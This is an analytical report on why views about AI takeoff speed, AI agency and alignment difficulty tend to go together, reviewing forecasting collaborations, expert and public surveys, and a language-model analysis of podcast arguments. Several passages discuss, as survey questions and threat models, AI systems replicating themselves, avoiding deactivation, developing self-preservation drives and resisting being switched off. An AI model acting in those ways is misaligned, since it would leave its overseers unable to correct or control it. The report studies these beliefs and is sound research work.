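In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two approaches to AI risk. People who take the "engineering" approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to grow. Those who take the "philosophy" approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips. Both groups expect AI with the wrong objectives to be a problem. The engineers point to cases such as social media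 algorithms, whereas the philosophers rely on conceptual arguments, are more confident, and think the problem could threaten human survival. Steinhardt argued that most machine-learning researchers underrate the philosophy approach, because AI systems gain new kinds of ability as they grow, which makes today's systems a poor guide to later ones.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly distinguished "reform" and "orthodox" camps that year, and placed himself in the reform camp. Reformers think that research on existing systems is one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas are promising, and that winning broad public support for AI policy is close to a moral duty. The orthodox expect a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate. These two differences don't have to go together. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on theory, yet they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*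 for the general public.

*Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* lists four differences in how people form beliefs and make decisions, based on its author's impressions from several years of reading. Some people accept a chain of reasoning as grounds for worry, while others want experiments or proofs. Among those who take abstract arguments seriously, some reason about how AI works and others compare it with a broad class of past cases. People also differ in how far they defer to experts and how much risk they tolerate. Risk tolerance can't explain why the three beliefs go together, because it affects what people want to do about a danger, not how likely they think it is. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could disagree about whether to stop building AI.

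Trust in long arguments could make someone more confident in all three beliefs, because people defend each of them by reasoning about systems that nobody has built. The arguments that there will be an intelligence explosion, that systems that plan will have goals, and that good behaviour in training can hide bad motives all take several steps.

Suppose each argument would make its conclusion 80% likely for someone who trusted it completely, while the record of past technologies suggests only 5%. A simple way to combine the two is

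belief = w × 80% + (1 − w) × 5%

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to theoretical arguments in general. Someone with a w of 0.8 will give each of the three beliefs a 65% chance, and someone with a w of 0.1 will give each 12.5%. If people differ only in w, the three beliefs will correlate perfectly, even though nothing about takeoff makes agency more likely. In the one-factor model, w would be the underlying factor.

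Long arguments also magnify small differences in trust. If an argument has five independent steps, someone who is 90% confident in each should be 59% confident in all five together, while someone who is 70% confident in each should be only 17% confident.

However, trust in theory doesn't always lead to pessimism. Christiano also relies on theory when he argues that takeoff will be gradual because somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. Similarly, according to the list of meta-cruxes, people who defer less tend to hold more confident opinions, which lead some to take AI risk extremely seriously and others to dismiss it. Trust in theory would therefore link the three beliefs only if most of the theoretical arguments people come across point towards danger. That may well be true, since people don't need an elaborate argument to expect life to go on as usual.

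### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after a tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

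The new project had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants. The organisers found the concerned group largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

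The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have contributed little to even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each group could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the lack of agreement.

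The groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median estimate of the year in which AI would take over from humans as the main influence on the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They also thought AI might remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet.

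Much of this 405-year difference is therefore about what happens after AI matches people at most work, so it is partly a disagreement about takeoff. It is also partly about agency, since a tool that people control would not displace them however capable it became. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asks whether the question covers a world where people defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Someone with that world in mind could answer "2045" without being worried.

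Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of long-term disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in all relevant fields
- how often AI systems will acquire goals whose pursuit could wipe out humanity
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The first is close to the belief about takeoff, and the second combines agency with alignment difficulty. Sceptics also argued that people would probably solve the alignment problem, while concerned participants said it is hard and nobody knows how to solve it. The two groups therefore differed on all three beliefs.

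That is weak evidence of a common source, because the organisers chose participants for their views on risk. Suppose people either hold or reject each of the three beliefs, and all eight combinations are equally common. A researcher who recruits only the most and least worried people will mostly get those who hold all three beliefs and those who hold none. The beliefs will then be strongly correlated among the recruits, even though they are unrelated in the wider population.

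Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in worldview beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient to catastrophe.

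These differences would not affect the three beliefs equally. Assuming that the world changes slowly is a direct reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but has little bearing on whether AI will have goals. The split between theory and experience is also imprecise, since the comparison with other species is itself an appeal to past cases. Both sides also argued from the number of conditions an outcome would require. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and a concerned participant answered that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

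Forecasting records could help show which approach works better. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. But this is only one question, and someone who is right about mathematics contests could still be wrong about extinction.

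### What would change their minds

If strict standards of evidence were the main reason for the sceptics' low estimates, the right evidence should bring those estimates close to the concerned group's. One question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned group's initial estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics'. Unless sceptics would want several such demonstrations, something besides standards of evidence must account for much of the gap.

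The type of demonstration also matters. Another question was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models in different fields pursuing aims such as survival or resources because these help with most other goals. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate. One concerned participant thought the effect would be easy to demonstrate, and one sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it.

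The groups differed more clearly over a theoretical result. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This fits the idea that the concerned group trusts theory more, but experts chosen by the concerned group would judge the solution, so the answers also depend on whom each side trusts.

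The question about replication was one of the best cruxes the project found for bringing the groups together, but the researchers expect it to close only about 5% of the gap. Bensinger and colleagues define a crux by how much it would change a person's mind, whereas this study's measure also depends on how likely the change is. The 5% figure comes from a pair of participants, one sceptical and one concerned, who start 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be 30.3 points apart after a "yes" and 19.2 points apart after a "no". Their combined forecasts give "yes" a 22% chance, so the average gap would fall to about 21.7 points. The study measures the reduction on a logarithmic scale, which gives 5.35%.

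The gap would therefore narrow mainly because concerned participants would worry less after a "no". The figure is low partly because someone who now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that new evidence will take them above 1%.

As of October 2026, the replication question could resolve "yes" at any time, but a "no", which accounts for most of the expected agreement, can't come before the end of 2030. A "yes" requires METR or a similar group to find all three abilities, so an AI agent merely escaping from a test environment would not be enough. People might also disagree about what a "yes" meant. One sceptic noted that a model might have these abilities only barely, and some concerned participants said a "yes" would reassure them that the tests had worked.

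The 5% figure is for one crux, and the researchers did not measure how the cruxes are related. They say in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that the cruxes are presumably not independent. For example, if METR finds signs of power-seeking, it is more likely that AI can also write and deploy other AI on its own. Answers to many cruxes might together close much of the gap if the cruxes were largely separate, but a second answer would add little to the first if they were all signs of one underlying fact.

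### A general feeling of doom

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, proposes a source that has less to do with reasoning. In a survey of climate experts by Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger, those who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit climate change were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger had expected people who doubted current efforts to be more open to an alternative. He guesses that the experts first decide how bad the future looks and then answer each specific question to match, which he calls a "general factor of doom".

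He suspects that something similar happens in AI alignment, and lists nine questions that could reveal it:

- when somebody will develop AGI
- how abrupt the takeoff will be
- whether two similar sets of values would be similarly good
- how hard it is to teach an AI a set of values
- how hard it is to make an AGI that accepts correction
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones
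- how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment
- how hard it is to design good rules for AI research
- how hard it is to put those rules into practice and enforce them

Heninger has a vague impression that many people's answers are correlated, but says he has no good evidence for this. A quick check of survey data from machine-learning researchers did not show a correlation.

He compares his idea to the halo effect, in which one good or bad belief about a person or brand colours someone's other beliefs about them. He also mentions mood affiliation, in which people respond to how an argument affects the mood around an issue instead of to the argument itself. But he thinks a general factor of doom is less emotional, because people have detailed and plausible arguments for their gloomy or cheerful futures. He is suspicious because each of these futures is so consistently bad or good.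 If each of his nine questions had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations. He suggests picking one at random and trying to describe a plausible future that fits it. During the Covid pandemic, he was too pessimistic about vaccines, one of which took only two days to design, and too optimistic about public health agencies.

Even the climate example has other explanations. One person who replied to Heninger suggested that experts oppose geoengineering because the better it works, the less urgent it seems to cut emissions, which is the remedy they prefer. Someone else pointed out that opposing a policy is different from thinking it would fail. The survey also found that experts were more supportive of geoengineering if they expected severe damage in their own country, which is not what we would expect if their opposition came from a general feeling of doom.

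Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that views on timelines, takeoff and overall risk ought to be strongly correlated, because if AGI comes soon and then improves quickly, the world has less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He was surprised that people's answers weren't more correlated. On this account, a correlation between beliefs about takeoff and about overall risk could simply reflect good reasoning. It is less obvious that beliefs about takeoff should be correlated with beliefs about agency, or about alignment difficulty if that means only the technical problem.

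Another commenter suggested that several pessimistic beliefs could come from a single view, that AGI is an "attractor state" which current research will fall into by default, with little warning. That would explain why someone expects short timelines, a fast takeoff, trouble with alignment and too little time to coordinate. But it would not explain why the same person thinks governments and companies would be incapable of coordinating even if they had time. The commenter thought some of this might come from another view, that it is hard to align anything, including institutions and civilisations. Kokotajlo agreed that beliefs the attractor view does not explain should be only mildly correlated with beliefs about timelines and takeoff, and said people should measure the actual correlation.

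Such a study would need a question that mood might affect but that has little to do with AI. Suppose views on takeoff and alignment difficulty correlate at 0.63, as in the invented example, and each also correlates at 0.3 with pessimism about the next pandemic. Among people who are equally pessimistic about pandemics, views on takeoff and alignment difficulty would still correlate at 0.59. If each correlated at 0.75 with pessimism about pandemics, that figure would fall to 0.15, which would suggest that mood explained most of the original correlation.

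Some forecasts from the adversarial collaboration offer evidence about mood, although the collaboration was not designed to test for it. If the concerned participants were gloomier in general, they should have given more pessimistic forecasts than the sceptics on most subjects.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
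| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia officially go to war by 2030, for a year or more | 11.5% | 2% |
| Experts broadly agree on an in-principle solution to alignment by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030 | 80% | 10% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

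The concerned group was gloomier about war, as we would expect if mood affected their forecasts, although some of them may have been thinking of wars over AI. But they were far more hopeful that the US would require testing, and the sceptics were slightly more worried about misuse. The sceptics' forecast for the next thousand years was also very gloomy. The groups differed far more about when the harm would come. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of these severe outcomes before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6%.

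These are rough figures from a small sample, and participants spent at most about ten minutes on each of the forecasts about war, testing and the solution to alignment. The concerned group may also have expected the US to require testing because they thought AI would soon frighten politicians. Still, it is hard to explain the whole pattern by one group's greater pessimism alone.

### Deference and camps

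People's beliefs can also be correlated because they come from the same writers. Suppose ten writers each derive their views on takeoff, agency and alignment from a single premise about intelligence, and a thousand readers each adopt one writer's conclusions. A survey of the readers would find strong correlations, and a researcher might infer that each reader had reasoned from the premise. But a reader who gave up the premise might keep the same views, because they depended on trust in the writer.

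The adversarial collaboration found signs that people relied heavily on the opinions of their own side. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say they had halved their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

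The question about alignment researchers would be expected to push the groups further apart. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, and if they didn't, concerned participants would become more worried while most sceptics wouldn't change their views. One sceptic said he wasn't sure the researchers' change of mind should affect his own view, because they seemed to think so differently from him, and that it would depend on their reasons.

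Rosenberg and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may defer to their peers, or they may assume that peers whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only if important new evidence appeared. The researchers find the second more likely, but they did not test it. One test would be to tell participants exactly what evidence had changed their peers' minds. If peers matter only as a sign of evidence, their change of mind should have little effect on participants who have already weighed that evidence. Under either interpretation, the result doesn't show that anyone adopted their beliefs about takeoff, agency and alignment together, because the question was about overall risk.

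Camps can also form around opinions that have little to do with one another. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls this ideological sorting, which forces people's opinions into mutually exclusive groups. In the stereotypes it examines, "Ethics" researchers care mainly about present harms such as discrimination, see the causes as social and reject the excitement about recent AI as hype. "Alignment" researchers care mainly about extinction, see the problem as technical and think the excitement is justified. But somebody could easily think that AI is improving very fast and that discrimination is its worst effect.

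Bristow and colleagues argue that real opinions don't divide neatly into two sides. People on both sides distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations, and many people fit neither stereotype. One of the main real differences is over whether people will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, which is one of the beliefs this report examines. But the two sides also differ in values. Alignment researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. This difference could lead two people to rank AI risks differently even if they agreed about takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty.

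Sorting makes it harder to tell where a correlation comes from, because when few people hold unusual combinations of opinions, researchers can't easily see which beliefs depend on one another. There are also fewer "surprising validators", people who support a view that their group usually rejects and who help each side understand the other. When people assume that anyone who expects a fast takeoff also expects extinction, someone who expects only the fast takeoff may stop mentioning it.

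People may also join a group because they already think as its members do. Someone who enjoys long theoretical arguments is probably more likely to spend time with people who write them. Personality might matter too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics in its project spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody measured these traits, and nine of the 11 sceptics had already proved to be unusually diligent forecasters, so the difference may just reflect how the organisers recruited people.

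Group membership and standards of evidence explain AI safety researchers' disagreements with outsiders better than their disagreements with one another. Christiano and Yudkowsky have spent years in the same small community, and both take theoretical arguments about future AI very seriously. They still disagree about how fast takeoff will be, which suggests that at least some of the dispute is about AI itself.

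## What surveys and recorded arguments show

None of the studies reported here has tested whether a one-factor model fits beliefs about takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty. Several measured one or two of these beliefs, and one used language models to break down the arguments that podcast guests gave for their views. Finding out how often the three beliefs go together requires asking many people separate questions about each, since a disagreement between two people can't show this. Testing for one underlying view also requires a question about at least one more belief, because a one-factor model fits almost any three correlations.

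### Two clusters in a survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

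Field found two clusters of beliefs. The "controllable tool" cluster consists of the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster consists of the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some disagreements over safety come from deeper differences in how experts think of AI. This is close to the idea that one view lies behind beliefs about takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty.

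The survey can't test that idea, because none of its nine statements is about the speed of takeoff. The closest are that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that existing machine-learning methods can produce it. Someone could expect AGI in forty years and still think it would far exceed human ability within a week of arriving.

Field didn't run a factor analysis either. The evidence for the clusters is mainly a network diagram, which links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The diagram also shows only five of the nine statements, which Field chose because they had the strongest correlations. It therefore covers just 10 of the 36 possible pairs and leaves out most of those that might have shown weak connections.

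The rule for drawing lines could split a single dimension into two clusters because, as Field describes it, only positive correlations get a line. Three of the five statements express doubt about the danger and two express concern. If one underlying view explained all the answers, with a loading of 0.6 on each statement of doubt and −0.6 on each statement of concern, statements on the same side would correlate at 0.36 and statements on opposite sides at −0.36. The diagram would then show the three statements of doubt as a triangle and the two statements of concern as a separate pair. Field's two clusters are groups of statements, not people, so they may just be the two ends of one scale.

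That would be consistent with a common source, but the five statements cover too few topics to show one. Two of them are about agency and nearly contradict each other, so we would expect people who accept one to reject the other whether or not their views share a source. Two more are about how seriously to take catastrophic risk. Only the statement about switching AI off has much to do with alignment difficulty, and it is about control. An engineer might think it very hard to give an AI the right goals and still expect to be able to switch it off.

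### Where safety researchers and academics part

Field also gives the average answers of safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The table's last column shows the gap between the averages for safety researchers and academics, divided by the standard deviation of all the answers to that statement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.43 |
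| We can always switch off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 0.85 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.67 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.49 |
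| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.35 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.13 |

Safety researchers and academics disagree widely about whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI, but only slightly about whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. Many academics seem to expect AI to develop this drive but think people could still switch the AI off. If so, the two groups disagree more about control than about agency.

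A single factor does not easily explain these two gaps. If one underlying view produced both, the gaps would have to be proportional to the loadings, as in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. The gap on self-preservation is 0.28 times the gap on the off switch, and no loading can exceed 1, so the loading for self-preservation could be at most 0.28. Belief in self-preservation drives would then be only weakly related to the view that is meant to explain it.

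The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since each average is a whole number of sevenths. In a group that small, chance would typically shift the average on self-preservation by about 0.4, so the real gap between the groups on that topic could be anywhere from zero to a full point. The gap on the off switch is too large to be due to chance, but seven people who mostly came from one fellowship programme may not be typical of their field.

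Industry respondents also gave answers that seem inconsistent. On average, they leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no goals or drives and that self-preservation drives will emerge. Perhaps half of them held one view and half the other. Or perhaps some people agree with most statements that sound reasonable, or read "future AIs" as next year's products and "sufficiently advanced AIs" as something much later. Any of these would make it harder to see how beliefs about agency correlate with other beliefs.

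Views on the moral status of AI barely correlated with the other beliefs. This counts against the possibility that a general tendency to see AI as someone rather than something underlies them all. People with that tendency should be more likely to believe both that AI will have drives and that its welfare matters. Field says that support for AI moral status was similar across the groups, but the seven safety researchers scored a full point higher than the academics. This gap is compatible with the weak correlation, because seven people have little effect on a correlation calculated from everyone.

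Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

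The survey also included a small experiment in which each person read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of near-term AI progress, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their ratings hardly changed. Field takes this as support for robust and coherent worldviews, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes typically varied by a point, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Each text also covered several subjects at once, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown whether changing one belief changes the others.

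### One factor of worry

*Study Report*, by Travis M., finds a single strong factor in opinions about AI, but among the American public and for questions about concern rather than takeoff, agency or alignment difficulty. The study, by the organisation Clearer Thinking, asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 things, including deepfakes, job losses, low-quality AI content, weaponised drones, superintelligence and the possibility that AI itself suffers.

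Every concern was positively correlated with every other, and the average correlation was 0.48. A factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half the variation in the answers. These two results are nearly the same fact, although Travis M. presents them as separate evidence for a general level of concern. If all 16 sets of answers correlated at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variation.

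The study measured worry, not what people expect to happen. A person may be very worried about superintelligence while thinking it unlikely, or think it likely and look forward to it. All 16 questions also had the same form and scale, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Some people choose strong words more readily than others, and that habit alone would make all the correlations positive.

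Still, the result shows that worries about things as different as low-quality AI content and killer drones can rise and fall together, even with no obvious chain of reasoning from one to the other. If a survey of experts found that people who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to be hard, the researchers would need to check whether general concern about AI explained the correlation. Such concern would produce much the same pattern as Heninger's "general factor of doom". Field's survey could have this problem, because two of the five statements in the network are about how much people should worry.

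Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, but all the demographic variables together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Political outlook and self-reported knowledge of AI barely predicted concern. Political allegiance is therefore a poor explanation for the public's worries, though these results are weak evidence about the much smaller camps within AI research.

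### Takeoff and risk in the larger surveys

The obvious place to look for a correlation between takeoff and risk is the series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Heninger looked at the 2022 survey when he proposed a general factor of doom, and saw no correlation in the three pairs of questions he checked. The surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pairs were:

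- whether technological progress would be ten times faster two years after such machines arrive, and the year by which they are as likely as not to exist
- whether AI would be vastly smarter than humans within two years of that point, and the chance of reaching it within 20 years
- the chance of extinction through loss of control, and the chance of reaching it within ten years

Each pair consists of a belief about when AI will reach human level and a belief about takeoff or extinction. The check therefore didn't cover the correlation between takeoff and extinction, which matters most here, and it was only a look at some graphs. Arrival dates are also a poor substitute for takeoff. Heninger notes that Christiano seems to think short timelines make a fast takeoff less likely, while other people link short timelines to a faster one. If both views are common, they could cancel out and leave no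 correlation between timelines and takeoff, even though everyone connects the two.

AI Impacts already has better data from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 researchers each received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the survey also answered two questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. If about 900 people answered each version of the takeoff question, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 with the risk answers would typically be off by only 0.025. AI Impacts published the code for a reanalysis of the survey in December 2024, so anyone with the individual answers could calculate the correlation quickly. This would supply one of the correlations that a one-factor model needs, but agency and alignment difficulty would still require their own questions.

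AI Impacts published the next survey in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and they answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of an equally lasting and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%.

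So researchers as a group came to expect advanced AI to arrive sooner and to be more dangerous, but the same people may not have changed their minds about both. One group might have brought its dates forward while another raised its estimate of the risk. The sample also changes from year to year, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle switch from one round number to the next.

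Answers to the survey also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, the predicted date moved from 2042 to 2098, although most people would expect the two events to happen at about the same time. If a small change of wording can move the answer by 56 years, answers about takeoff and risk could easily be weakly correlated even if people's underlying views were closely connected.

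Interviews avoid some of this trouble, because researchers can explain what they mean. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

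Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the concerns they raised most often were that power would be concentrated and that progress would speed up behind closed doors. A person can thus take a fast takeoff seriously and worry mainly about who controls the technology. The group was small and unusually interested in the subject, and ten came through referrals and personal contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

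### Belief in a new paradigm

Field's survey offers some evidence that alarm about AI does not usually come from expecting a discontinuity. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks today's methods will never reach superintelligence and a very different paradigm will. If worried people usually reasoned this way, they should have less confidence in existing methods than everyone else. But in the survey, safety researchers were the group most inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI.

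The likely reason is that most people who think new methods are needed treat this as a reason to worry less. One respondent gave "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. A survey with questions only about the need for a breakthrough would group Byrnes with people who think the whole subject is science fiction.

Belief in a coming breakthrough is also more common than Byrnes's picture of the safety field might suggest. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19.4% were sure that current methods were enough. For superintelligence, the share expecting to need a breakthrough rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle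 l'humanité ?*

In the same survey, 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The two shares add up to 133%, so at least a third of the researchers must have held both views. Yet when Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose economic and political effects, and fewer chose misalignment. Many researchers evidently expect an abrupt change but worry more about what people will do than about the AI's own goals.

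Specialists in AI risk don't agree on one main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk, read one another's anonymous reasoning and revised their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three, 23.5% centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation, the three most common choices. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so they agreed only moderately more than chance would predict.

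### Risk estimates inside the safety field

Broad surveys might miss a common source of the three beliefs if only people who have thought hard about AI risk have worked out views on takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger 2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended.

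The median answers were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to more than 95% on both. These people shared a profession, read many of the same writers and mostly took theoretical arguments seriously, so trust in long arguments can't be the main reason their answers differed so much.

The survey didn't ask about takeoff or agency, so it can't show whether those beliefs account for the spread in answers. The comments show that a person's overall worry is only loosely tied to one technical question. Several people answered 50% to the second question, but their answers to the first were 50%, 20%, 15% and 10%. One respondent, who answered 20% and 90%, thought that technical research was necessary, but so was a great deal else. Another gave three reasons for such a gap: developers might ignore a solution, competition might make safe systems uneconomic, or alignment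 might be impossible.

The last reason makes the first question a misleading measure of alignment difficulty. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will give a low number because little research is needed, but so will someone who thinks it is impossible, because no amount of research would help. In a factor analysis of these answers, the two people who disagree most about difficulty would look alike.

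### Arguments from a podcast

Questionnaires record what people believe but rarely why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover the reasons from transcripts of nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The podcast features two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and critics of AI. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

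Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and their premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision at each step. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but never stated, and 76% of the conclusions had at least one.

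Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the resulting 9,182 pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The next step was to find premises that contradicted each other and label each contradiction as root or derivative. A contradiction was derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another disagreement, and root otherwise.

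The models found 19,499 disagreements in 7,477 pairs, about 2.6 per pair, and marked 12,761 of them as roots, about 1.7 per pair. If every pair has at least one root, at least 29% of pairs have exactly one, because otherwise the average would be higher. About 40% of the roots were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. The speakers disagreed mostly about what AI will do, and much less about what would be good or bad.

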